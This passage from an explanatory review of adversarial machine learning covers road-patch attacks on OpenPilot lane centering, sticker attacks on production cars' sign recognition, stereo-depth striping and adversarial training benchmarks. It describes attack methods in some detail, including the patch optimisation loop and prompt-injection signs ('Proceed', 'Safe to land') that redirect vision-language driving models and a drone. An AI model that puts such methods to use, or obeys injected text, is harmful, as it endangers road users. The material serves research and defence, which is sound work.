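where v is its speed, r the rate at which the front wheels turn, t the time and L the distance between the axles. With axles 2.65 metres apart and front wheels that turn 1° for every 15° of the steering wheel, this comes to about 0.74t³ metres at 45 mph. The car is 9 cm off course after half a second and 74 cm after a second. A car in the middle of a 3.6-metre highway lane touches the line after 73.5 cm, so about twenty wrong frames in a row are enough.

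The error is hard to sustain because the car's movement changes what the camera sees. Once the car starts to turn left, the next frames show the patch from further left and at a different angle, and a pattern computed for the original course may stop working. Averaging over random views, the usual method for printed objects, only partly helps because each view depends on how the patch affected the steering in earlier frames.

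### Simulated motion and a bent lane

Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's response while they computed the patch. They needed only one recorded drive along the road, without the patch:

1. Convert each recorded frame into a view from above and paste the current patch onto the road.
2. Shift and rotate that view to match where the attacked car would be, then convert it back into a camera image.
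3. Run OpenPilot on the image to get a steering angle.
4. Calculate the car's next position and heading from its speed, dimensions and steering, and go back to step 2 for the next frame.

Shifting the view leaves gaps at the edges of the image, but the lane detector uses only the central part.

The other difficulty was what to optimise. The natural goal is a large steering angle, but the program cannot trace a gradient back through OpenPilot's steering calculation to the pixels. Sato and colleagues used the slope of the planned path instead. Leaving out a term that keeps the pattern faint, their objective is

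sum over all frames of (sum of the path's slope at points along it).

Raising this sum bends the path left, and lowering it bends the path right. The steering follows the bend because it is designed to keep the car on the path. The program averages the gradients from all frames, giving more weight to frames where the patch looks larger, then adjusts the patch and simulates the drive again. It stops when the simulated car has drifted far enough.

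The patch could contain only grey or white marks, all dimmer than the real lane lines, on an asphalt-coloured background. In the main tests, the marks could cover at most half of the patch. Wherever the patch covered a lane line, Sato and colleagues redrew the line in the same place. A driver can therefore still see the correct lane, which makes the patch a clearer adversarial example than stickers at an intersection with no painted lines. The attacker needs full access to the lane-centering software, but anyone can download OpenPilot.

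### Eighty scenarios

For the main test, Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips of a person driving a Toyota in California, half on highways and half on local roads. They attacked each clip twice, once aiming to steer the car left and once right, which gave 80 scenarios. The patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, and existed only in the edited footage.

Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the simulated car drifted at least 73.5 cm on a highway, or 28.5 cm on a narrower local road, within 2.5 seconds. They took 2.5 seconds as a driver's average reaction time to a hazard.

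| Marks on the patch | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| Medium | 100% | 0.887 s |
| Strongest | 100% | 0.886 s |

The choice of reaction time matters little, because even the shorter times that Jing and colleagues cite are longer than the attack took. But the test ends when the car reaches the lane line, and a driver who reacts after that may still be able to steer back before a crash.

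A driver might also take over on seeing the patch. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than a quarter said they would do so before the attack took effect, even with the strongest marks. With the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15% said they would take over 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, about the same share as for a clean patch. People in a moving car may behave differently.

Two simpler attacks did much worse. With a 12-metre patch, the full method succeeded in 66% of scenarios. A patch optimised for random views of a single frame never succeeded, and a white line drawn in the same area worked in 2.5%. At 36 metres, the full method succeeded in 100% of scenarios, the single-frame patch in 50% and the white line in 54%. Modelling the car's movement therefore made a large difference. The white line was a stronger version of the Tesla stickers, so its poor result suggests that false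 lines work mainly where there are no real ones.

The method also worked on lane detectors from three OpenPilot versions, with success rates of at least 90%. A patch made for one of them fooled another 63% of the time on average. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* extends the comparison to four types of lane detector, each connected to OpenPilot's steering. It also reports how often, without an attack, the simulated car strays more than 73.5 cm from the human driver's course with each detector, since an attack would look more effective than it is if the car already drove badly.

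*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) argues that the same kind of simulation should also be used to evaluate how good a lane detector is. The paper's metric is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre over a whole drive. A score on fixed images misses this, because in a real drive the detector's earlier outputs determine which images come next.

### Crashes in simulation and in a real car

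Tests on edited footage don't include the effects of printing, lighting or a real camera. Sato and colleagues tested these effects by placing a printed road and patch, at one-twelfth scale, in front of OpenPilot's own camera. The software output a steering angle of 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the predicted 23.4°. The patch produced an angle of 20° to 24° under each of 12 lighting conditions, from about the brightness of sunset to that of an overcast midday.

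The researchers then ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator, with a concrete barrier beside the lane in one scene and an oncoming truck in the other. In each scene, the car started ten times from each of 18 positions, and it crashed in all 360 runs. The patch was 70 metres long, about twice as long as the longest one in the edited footage.

In the last test, a real 2019 Toyota Camry drove at about 28 mph on a dead-end road with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. Sato and colleagues recorded the lane detector's false output in the simulator and fed it directly into the car's software, without putting a patch on the road. The Camry hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false output and in none of the ten runs without it.

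The Camry's own safety functions were switched on but did not prevent any of the collisions. The forward-collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. According to the manual, it brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, and the boxes came into the car's path late. OpenPilot's lane-departure warning also never triggered, because it relied on the same lane detector as the steering.

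Together, these tests cover every step from the printed patch to the collision, but no single drive included them all. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they had no private test track and that OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 28 mph.

### Published attacks on four production cars

Researchers have tested sign recognition on a wider range of recent cars than any other function. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They name five possible models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they used.

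Wang and colleagues rebuilt three published attacks that make a detector miss a sign: the sticker design that Eykholt's group had made for detectors, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. Since the cars' software is secret, they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. The tests took place on the roof of a car park, where they drove past each altered sign three times.

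The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Jia and colleagues had also reported fooling a production car, but their attack failed on all four cars in this test.

Both successful attacks used stop signs and fooled the same car, which still read altered speed limit signs correctly. In the original papers, the two patterns fooled other detectors less than half the time, so this car was easier to fool than the academic models.

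Three runs can't rule out an attack that works some of the time, since one that succeeds on half of all drives would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also judged success by the sign shown on the dashboard and didn't test whether a car would brake or change its speed.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that some cars kept a sign in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object that is no longer detected for three seconds at most.

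Memory has opposite effects on hiding a sign and faking one. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed throughout the approach, because one correct detection is enough for the car to remember it. For a false sign, a single success is enough. If the car has m separate chances to detect the sign, and an attack works with probability p each time, the overall success rates are

pᵐ for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ for faking one.

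With five chances and p = 0.5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

A sticker's average success over all frames can therefore be misleading. The table shows how well the three attacks hid a stop sign from the detectors they were designed for when the attacker had full access. The last column gives Wang and colleagues' estimate for a car with memory at normal road speeds.

| Attack | Frames in which it hid the sign | Estimated success against a car with memory |
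|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have detected and remembered it. Zhao and colleagues' attack with a false stop sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6%.

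These estimates multiply the success rates at different distances as if they were independent. On a real approach, the same sticker in the same light may well fail or succeed at several distances together, so the true rates for hiding are probably somewhat higher.

Memory also explains less of the road results than Wang and colleagues suggest. No attack fooled the one car that did not remember signs, while two attacks fooled a car that did. A simpler explanation for most of the failed attacks is that the patterns did not transfer. Slow driving also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. From 50 metres away, a car has about 22 seconds to detect it once at 5 mph, but less than four at 30 mph.

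### Other sensors, maps and the driver

The lane-departure warning in the Camry failed because the attack had misled its only source of information. A check that uses a different source has a better chance of catching the error. Sato and colleagues point out that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect lane paint because paint reflects the laser differently from asphalt. A detailed map could show that the road is straight when the camera system wrongly detects a bend.

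They did not test lidar or detailed maps as defenses. When they wrote, driver-assistance systems generally used neither. Lidar cost at least $4,000 per sensor, and companies have to keep detailed maps up to date for every road. A map check would also raise false alarms whenever the car's estimate of its position was slightly off. They did test five ways of filtering the camera image, including blurring and compression. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time at every setting that didn't harm normal driving.

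Wang and colleagues cite attacks that jam or deceive lidar and radar. But to mislead a car that compares its camera with lidar, an attacker would usually have to produce the same false lane or obstacle in both, which is harder than fooling one sensor.

A second camera is a weaker check because it works on the same principle. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (June 2026) describes an attack that scratches a camera's lens so that light flares distort its estimates of distance. The paper reports that the attack still worked on a stereo camera whose other lens was clean. Unlike a road patch, this attack requires someone to tamper with the car.

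The remaining safeguard is the driver, and the evidence for it comes mostly from simulation. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulated driver takeovers and automatic safety functions during attacks on the car's perception. It found that timely intervention by either was important for preventing accidents, but that the safety functions could conflict with one another. A driver can therefore help only if the attack is slow enough, and the road patch took less than a second.

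### Stripes that distort stereo depth

More sensitive emergency braking might have stopped the Camry, but it would also make a car easier to stop with an obstacle that isn't there. Stereo cameras offer a way to do this. Two cameras side by side see a nearby object at slightly different positions, and the car calculates its distance from the difference:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift in pixels.

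If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are 30 cm apart, a car 15 metres ahead appears 20 pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. To measure this shift, the software has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in one image matches the neighbouring stripes in the other just as well as it matches the correct one. The software could then measure a shift of 30 pixels, which would put the car at 10 metres, or 10 pixels, which would put it at 30 metres.

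The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a September 2026 test in which researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of that vehicle closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks.

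A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The researchers also developed defences that recognise repeated patterns or change how the neural networks respond to them, and tested these on a real vehicle. Their paper is due in November, and the university's announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences.

*DepthVanish* (2025) had already used repeated textures to mislead stereo systems, although the announcement calls the weakness previously overlooked. Repeating a texture without gaps worked poorly as a physical patch. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which produced stripes, worked much better and also fooled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) came closer to driving conditions by using a small ground vehicle that approached the patches and stopped two metres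 away. The vehicle had no lidar, so the researchers had to estimate the true distances.

### Signs with written commands

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Such a model can read a sign that says "Proceed" and treat it as an order. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) searched for signs that cause this error. A language model suggested short phrases and used each failure to improve its next suggestions, then a second search combined the best phrases with different colours. The attacker could query the target model and knew its instructions, but could not see its weights.

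The driving test used DriveLM, a system that prompts a model with a series of questions about six camera views and then chooses an action. With GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of tests. On street scenes that the search had not used, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. With InternVL, an open model, the rate on new scenes was 51.3%, but it was already 33.1% without a sign.

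These were edited still images, and no car moved. In a physical test, the researchers printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car with another robot in its way. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when it was beside the path, compared with 4.3% without a sign. Only a simulated drone acted on its model's answers throughout a test. A sign that read "Safe to land" led it to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

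A lane detector misled by a road patch identifies a lane that isn't there. GPT-4o, by contrast, read the sign correctly, detected the robot in front and even mentioned the risk of a collision, but it treated "Proceed onward" as evidence that it was safe to drive. Its error was in choosing whose instructions to follow. Computer-security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection, and making a network less sensitive to small pixel changes would not prevent it.

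The distinction isn't absolute, because the signs' appearance also mattered. DriveLM stopped for pedestrians despite one "Proceed" sign, but drove on when the same word appeared in different colours. The wording had the larger effect, though. When the attacker wanted the car to proceed, the full search succeeded in 84.2% of tests, compared with 66.2% for a well-chosen phrase in plain colours and 58.3% for optimised colours without a search for the phrase. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked.

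Ignoring all text would be unsafe, since drivers have to obey written signs at roadworks. In edited street scenes from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a driving model turned right because of an advertisement. It also drove past a "Road Closed" sign when told to drive forward. After the researchers added checks, it stopped at the closed road, but a few selected scenes don't show how reliable such checks are.

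### What is known about current cars

In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) writes that command signs aren't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. He also argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car would still sense cross traffic and brake. That is reasonable for a car with several working sensors, but the Camry's emergency braking is a reason not to assume that ordinary driver assistance would also brake.

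The best recent evidence on production cars comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied sign displays on four models. Sato and colleagues tested versions of OpenPilot from around 2019 and say it is unclear whether systems from Tesla or General Motors are vulnerable to the same patches. Neither study included a robotaxi. Robotaxis commonly carry lidar and use detailed maps, which give them checks that the tested systems lacked, but they have no driver ready to take the wheel.

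Researchers carried out all the attacks in these studies as experiments, so the studies provide no evidence of how often anyone tries such an attack maliciously. A malicious attack could be hard to recognise, because a crash investigator might see nothing unusual in a patch designed to look like a dirty road repair.

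## Training networks on adversarial examples

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, trains a network to correctly label examples generated to mislead it. Nearly all research on it uses small pixel changes to photographs, not road patches or stickers.

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, but their search for adversarial images was too slow for large experiments. The fast gradient sign method made this training practical because it needs only one extra gradient per image.

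### Training with one gradient step

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the altered image the same weight as the original:

minimise ½·loss(x, y) + ½·loss(x + ε·sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)), y).

During adversarial training, the program recomputes the perturbation each time it uses an image, so the examples always target the network's current weights. On MNIST, this prevented most of the errors on digits altered with the fast gradient sign method. On unaltered digits, the average error rate was 0.78%, slightly lower than the 1.14% of a network of the same size trained without adversarial examples. When the network still misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

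Those altered digits came from the same single-step attack that the network had trained on. A network can learn to resist that attack without resisting others, because one gradient step reaches only one point within the budget, and training can lower the loss at that point while leaving it high nearby.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that training on single-step adversarial examples can fail completely on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 4/255, a network trained this way classified 61.58% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With a budget of 8/255, it classified 0.00% correctly under AutoAttack, despite classifying 84.89% of ordinary images correctly. A single step finds nearly the worst perturbation within the smaller budget because the loss is closer to linear over that shorter distance.

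### The worst perturbation within the budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. A network is robust if it performs well under the worst perturbation within the budget. Training should therefore choose the weights θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of max loss(x + r, y; θ), where the maximum is over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

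The attacker chooses r to maximize the loss, and the defender trains the network to minimize that maximum. Ordinary training is the special case ε = 0. If the loss is small enough for every permitted r, no method of attack can succeed within the budget. This guarantee does not cover changes outside the budget.

No one can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. One training step then works as follows:

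1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Keep the weights fixed and change the pixels in several small steps, each of which raises the loss.
3. Keep the altered images fixed and change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on them.
4. Discard the altered images and repeat with the next batch.

The four-pixel classifier had weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.6, and the attack changed the pixels to (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6), which lowered the score from 0.17 to −0.05. To raise the score of the altered image, training adds a small multiple of its pixel values to the weights. If the multiple is 0.1, the weights become 0.55, −0.24, 0.83 and −0.54. The original image now scores 0.272. The worst perturbation of 0.1 per pixel lowers that by 0.216, to 0.056, so the label no longer changes.

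An update on the unaltered image would also have raised the score to 0.272, but the absolute values of the weights would still have added up to 2.2, so the attacker could still have lowered the score by 0.22. The adversarial update reduces that sum to 2.16. The difference is tiny after one update, but many adversarial updates remove weights that help the attacker more than they help classification.

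Mądry and colleagues also checked whether projected gradient descent comes close to the true maximum loss. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar. This makes it unlikely that another gradient-based attack would do much better, though it can't exclude a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that the searches missed.

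### What the attack steps cost

An ordinary training step runs the network forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradient. Each attack step also needs one forward and one backward pass, so ten attack steps and one weight update take eleven of each. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that this takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. The ratio is probably below eleven because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights, only for the pixels. The program can't reuse the altered images because they are computed for weights that the next update changes.

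Researchers have therefore tried to make single-step training more reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that collapsed in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a ResNet-18 averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under another strong attack, its accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of that of a network trained with several attack steps.

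Single-step methods do worse with large budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a common single-step method was only about a point behind ten-step training at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. At 32/255 its robust accuracy was zero, although ten-step training reached only 4.13%. Another way to save computation is to attack only some of the training images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reports that this cuts the adversarial part of the computation by up to a factor of three, with similar robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

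### The first robust networks

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows how many test images the resulting network classified correctly.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| Seven steps | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps | 45.8% |
| Seven steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| Seven steps, computed on an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

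Perturbations made for an ordinary network hardly affected the adversarially trained one, so testing with those alone would have made it look almost invulnerable. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack tried.

Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A robust classifier has to keep a whole region around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which can require a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of that size.

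They concluded that secure neural networks were "within reach". Progress on CIFAR-10 has since been substantial, but much slower than that suggests.

### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks robust networks on a public leaderboard, mostly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A 2020 version of the leaderboard lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%, slightly lower than their own tests had found. The table shows selected later entries, all for an L∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNets are convolutional networks with unusually wide layers, and the two numbers in their names give their depth and width.

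| Year | Main change | WideResNet | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training with projected gradient descent | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances ordinary and robust accuracy | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra images without human labels | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
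| 2021 | Images from a diffusion model | 70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Images from better diffusion models | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | More generated images and a larger network | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row shows Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which was still first on the leaderboard in May 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it as first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) instead names a modified version of a same-sized network as the most robust, with 75.28%, but that version scores 73.10% on the leaderboard.

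Extra data accounts for much of the improvement. The 2020 network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra images, while the same design reached 57.14% without them. Increasing the network's size helped less. In the 2021 work with generated images, a 28-10 network reached 63.38% and a larger 70-16 network reached 66.10%. By 2023, a 28-10 network trained with better generated images reached 67.31%, more than the much larger network of 2020.

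In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, even in a simple model of the data, a robust classifier can need far more training examples than an ordinary one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarial training overfits them easily. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first reduction in the size of its weight updates, then fell significantly as training continued.

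Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise from static, can supply almost any number of extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them to train their best network. They mixed in real CIFAR-10 images at a rate of one for every seven generated ones, but another of their networks reached 71.7% with generated images alone.

### How far more computation can go

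To find out how much further this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on generated datasets of various sizes and qualities. They fitted the results with the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but neither reduces E.

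By the formula, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights and the same training computation reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. For high-quality images, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate, according to the formula.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real ones. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. Their record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and applies to one family of networks, so the exact limit is uncertain. But it makes it implausible that extra computation alone will solve even this small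 benchmark, and the researchers call for better algorithms and network designs.

### When the attack changes the correct label

Adversarial training also makes a network's weights and gradients easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network formed more localised, recognisable patterns. Tsipras and colleagues later found that the largest pixel gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to follow the edges of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like noise.

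An attack that follows the gradients of a robust network's loss with respect to the input tends to produce changes that people can recognise. In a 32×32 image, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range can sometimes add enough features of another object to mislead a person too.

To estimate human accuracy on adversarial images, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled them. The people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit predicted by the formula.

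The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four people recognised the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Such images aren't adversarial examples under the four-condition definition, because their correct label has changed. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

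That correction probably raises the network's score too much. The researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's errors, so any it labelled "correctly" still count in its favour. The people also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, which suggests that some images were hard to recognise before the attack, and three members of the research team are a small and unrepresentative panel. Still, to get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would have to give some images their original label when people no longer read them that way.

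### Lower accuracy on ordinary images

Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points, from the 95.2% that the same design had reached with ordinary training. Bunzel made similar comparisons for 186 networks from RobustBench. For about half of them, he found a published result for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. The table's last column gives the average loss for this half. The two columns before it describe the most robust network that Croce and colleagues list for each collection and budget.

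| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet figure is less impressive than it looks beside the one for CIFAR-10, because the L∞ budget is half as large. Much of the progress on ImageNet has come from newer architectures. The best entry is a large vision transformer, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 had 29.22% robust accuracy and 62.56% ordinary accuracy.

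Comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training better than comparing it with the best classifier of any kind. The second comparison is harsher. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust networks are on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which is 99.5% accurate. This figure is more relevant to someone choosing a classifier, who doesn't have to use the same architecture.

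### Whether the loss is inevitable

In the data model that Tsipras and colleagues studied, weak features carry real information, so no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Photographs may not fit that model, and several results suggest that at least part of the loss in accuracy is avoidable.

Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier became slightly more accurate on ordinary digits after adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 records, accuracy rose between 2017 and 2024 from 87.14% to 93.68% on ordinary images and from 44.04% to 73.71% on adversarial ones. The early networks were therefore not at a fixed limit where a gain in one required a loss in the other. The 2024 network is only about a point less accurate on ordinary images than the ordinarily trained network that RobustBench uses for comparison, but the comparison network was trained without generated images and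 might have improved with them too.

Combining two networks narrows the gap further. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system, mixes the answers of a robust classifier with those of a more accurate ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, its ordinary accuracy is 95.19%, slightly higher than the comparison network's 94.78%, and its robust accuracy is 69.71%. On ImageNet, its ordinary accuracy is 81.48% and its robust accuracy is 58.50%. Each image must go through both networks, and the robust accuracy is somewhat below the record.

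Bunzel found two robust networks that were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.40 and 0.39 percentage points, but the evidence is weak. The first comparison, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, was between networks with related but different architectures. The second, on ImageNet, used the same architecture, but the ordinary network's accuracy came from the original training recipe rather than a later, better one.

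People recognise both ordinary images and most of the altered ones, which is the strongest reason to think that a network could resist attacks without losing accuracy. No trained network yet matches the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers while resisting attacks, and it is not known how much of the gap comes from the training methods and how much from limited data.

### Changes the network has not trained on

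Adversarial training offers much less protection against perturbations larger than the limit used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a limit of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when perturbations were slightly larger.

Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling natural changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, but three networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations classified only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog reduces the contrast of the whole picture, which can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255.

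Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves accuracy on average across many kinds of blur, noise, weather and compression. One network trained with an L∞ budget classified 82.82% of such images correctly, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. Networks trained by other methods specifically for these disturbances do better still, and the best classified 92.78% correctly.

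## Testing and proving that a network is robust

Leaderboards rank adversarially trained networks by robust accuracy, which depends on the attack used to measure it. If an attack may change each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture by at most 8/255, each value can take up to 17 brightness levels, so there are up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of the picture. An attack tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If it finds one that the network gets wrong, the network isn't robust on that picture, but an adversarial example may still exist even if the attack finds none.

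Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a critic of a defence needs only one attack that works, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, which turned out to be close to zero for many published defences.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make a network less sensitive by training it on another network's probabilities:

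1. Train a network in the usual way, but divide its scores by a constant T, for example 100, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image. For a handwritten 7, these might be 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train another network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the labels, again dividing its scores by T.
4. Leave out the division when classifying new images.

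In tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of the saliency map attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the improvement to much smaller gradients, which distillation could shrink by a factor of 10³⁰. But the gradients were so small mainly because of the last step. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 3 and 1, which the softmax converts to 88% and 12%. The distilled network's scores would be about 300 and 100. Without the division, the lower probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit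 numbers that networks commonly use. The gradient of the loss then also rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. But the same class has the higher score, and the decision boundary has not moved.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the saliency map attack by dividing the scores by T again and slightly changing how it picks pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 4.7% of the pixels. The attacks that Carlini and Wagner built around the scores instead of the probabilities succeeded on every image under L0, L2 and L∞, and needed about as much distortion as they did on an ordinary network.

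However, dividing the scores by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone who had tried this fix only on that method would have concluded that distillation was an effective defense.

### Hidden gradients

A defence masks gradients when it deprives an attack of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence for the four-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Raising a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 now has no effect on the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero and a gradient attack leaves the image unchanged. But the altered image found earlier, (0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6), still gets the wrong label because rounding doesn't change it. An attacker can find it by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

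Athalye and colleagues looked for this problem in nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access, but none offered a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, for three different reasons:

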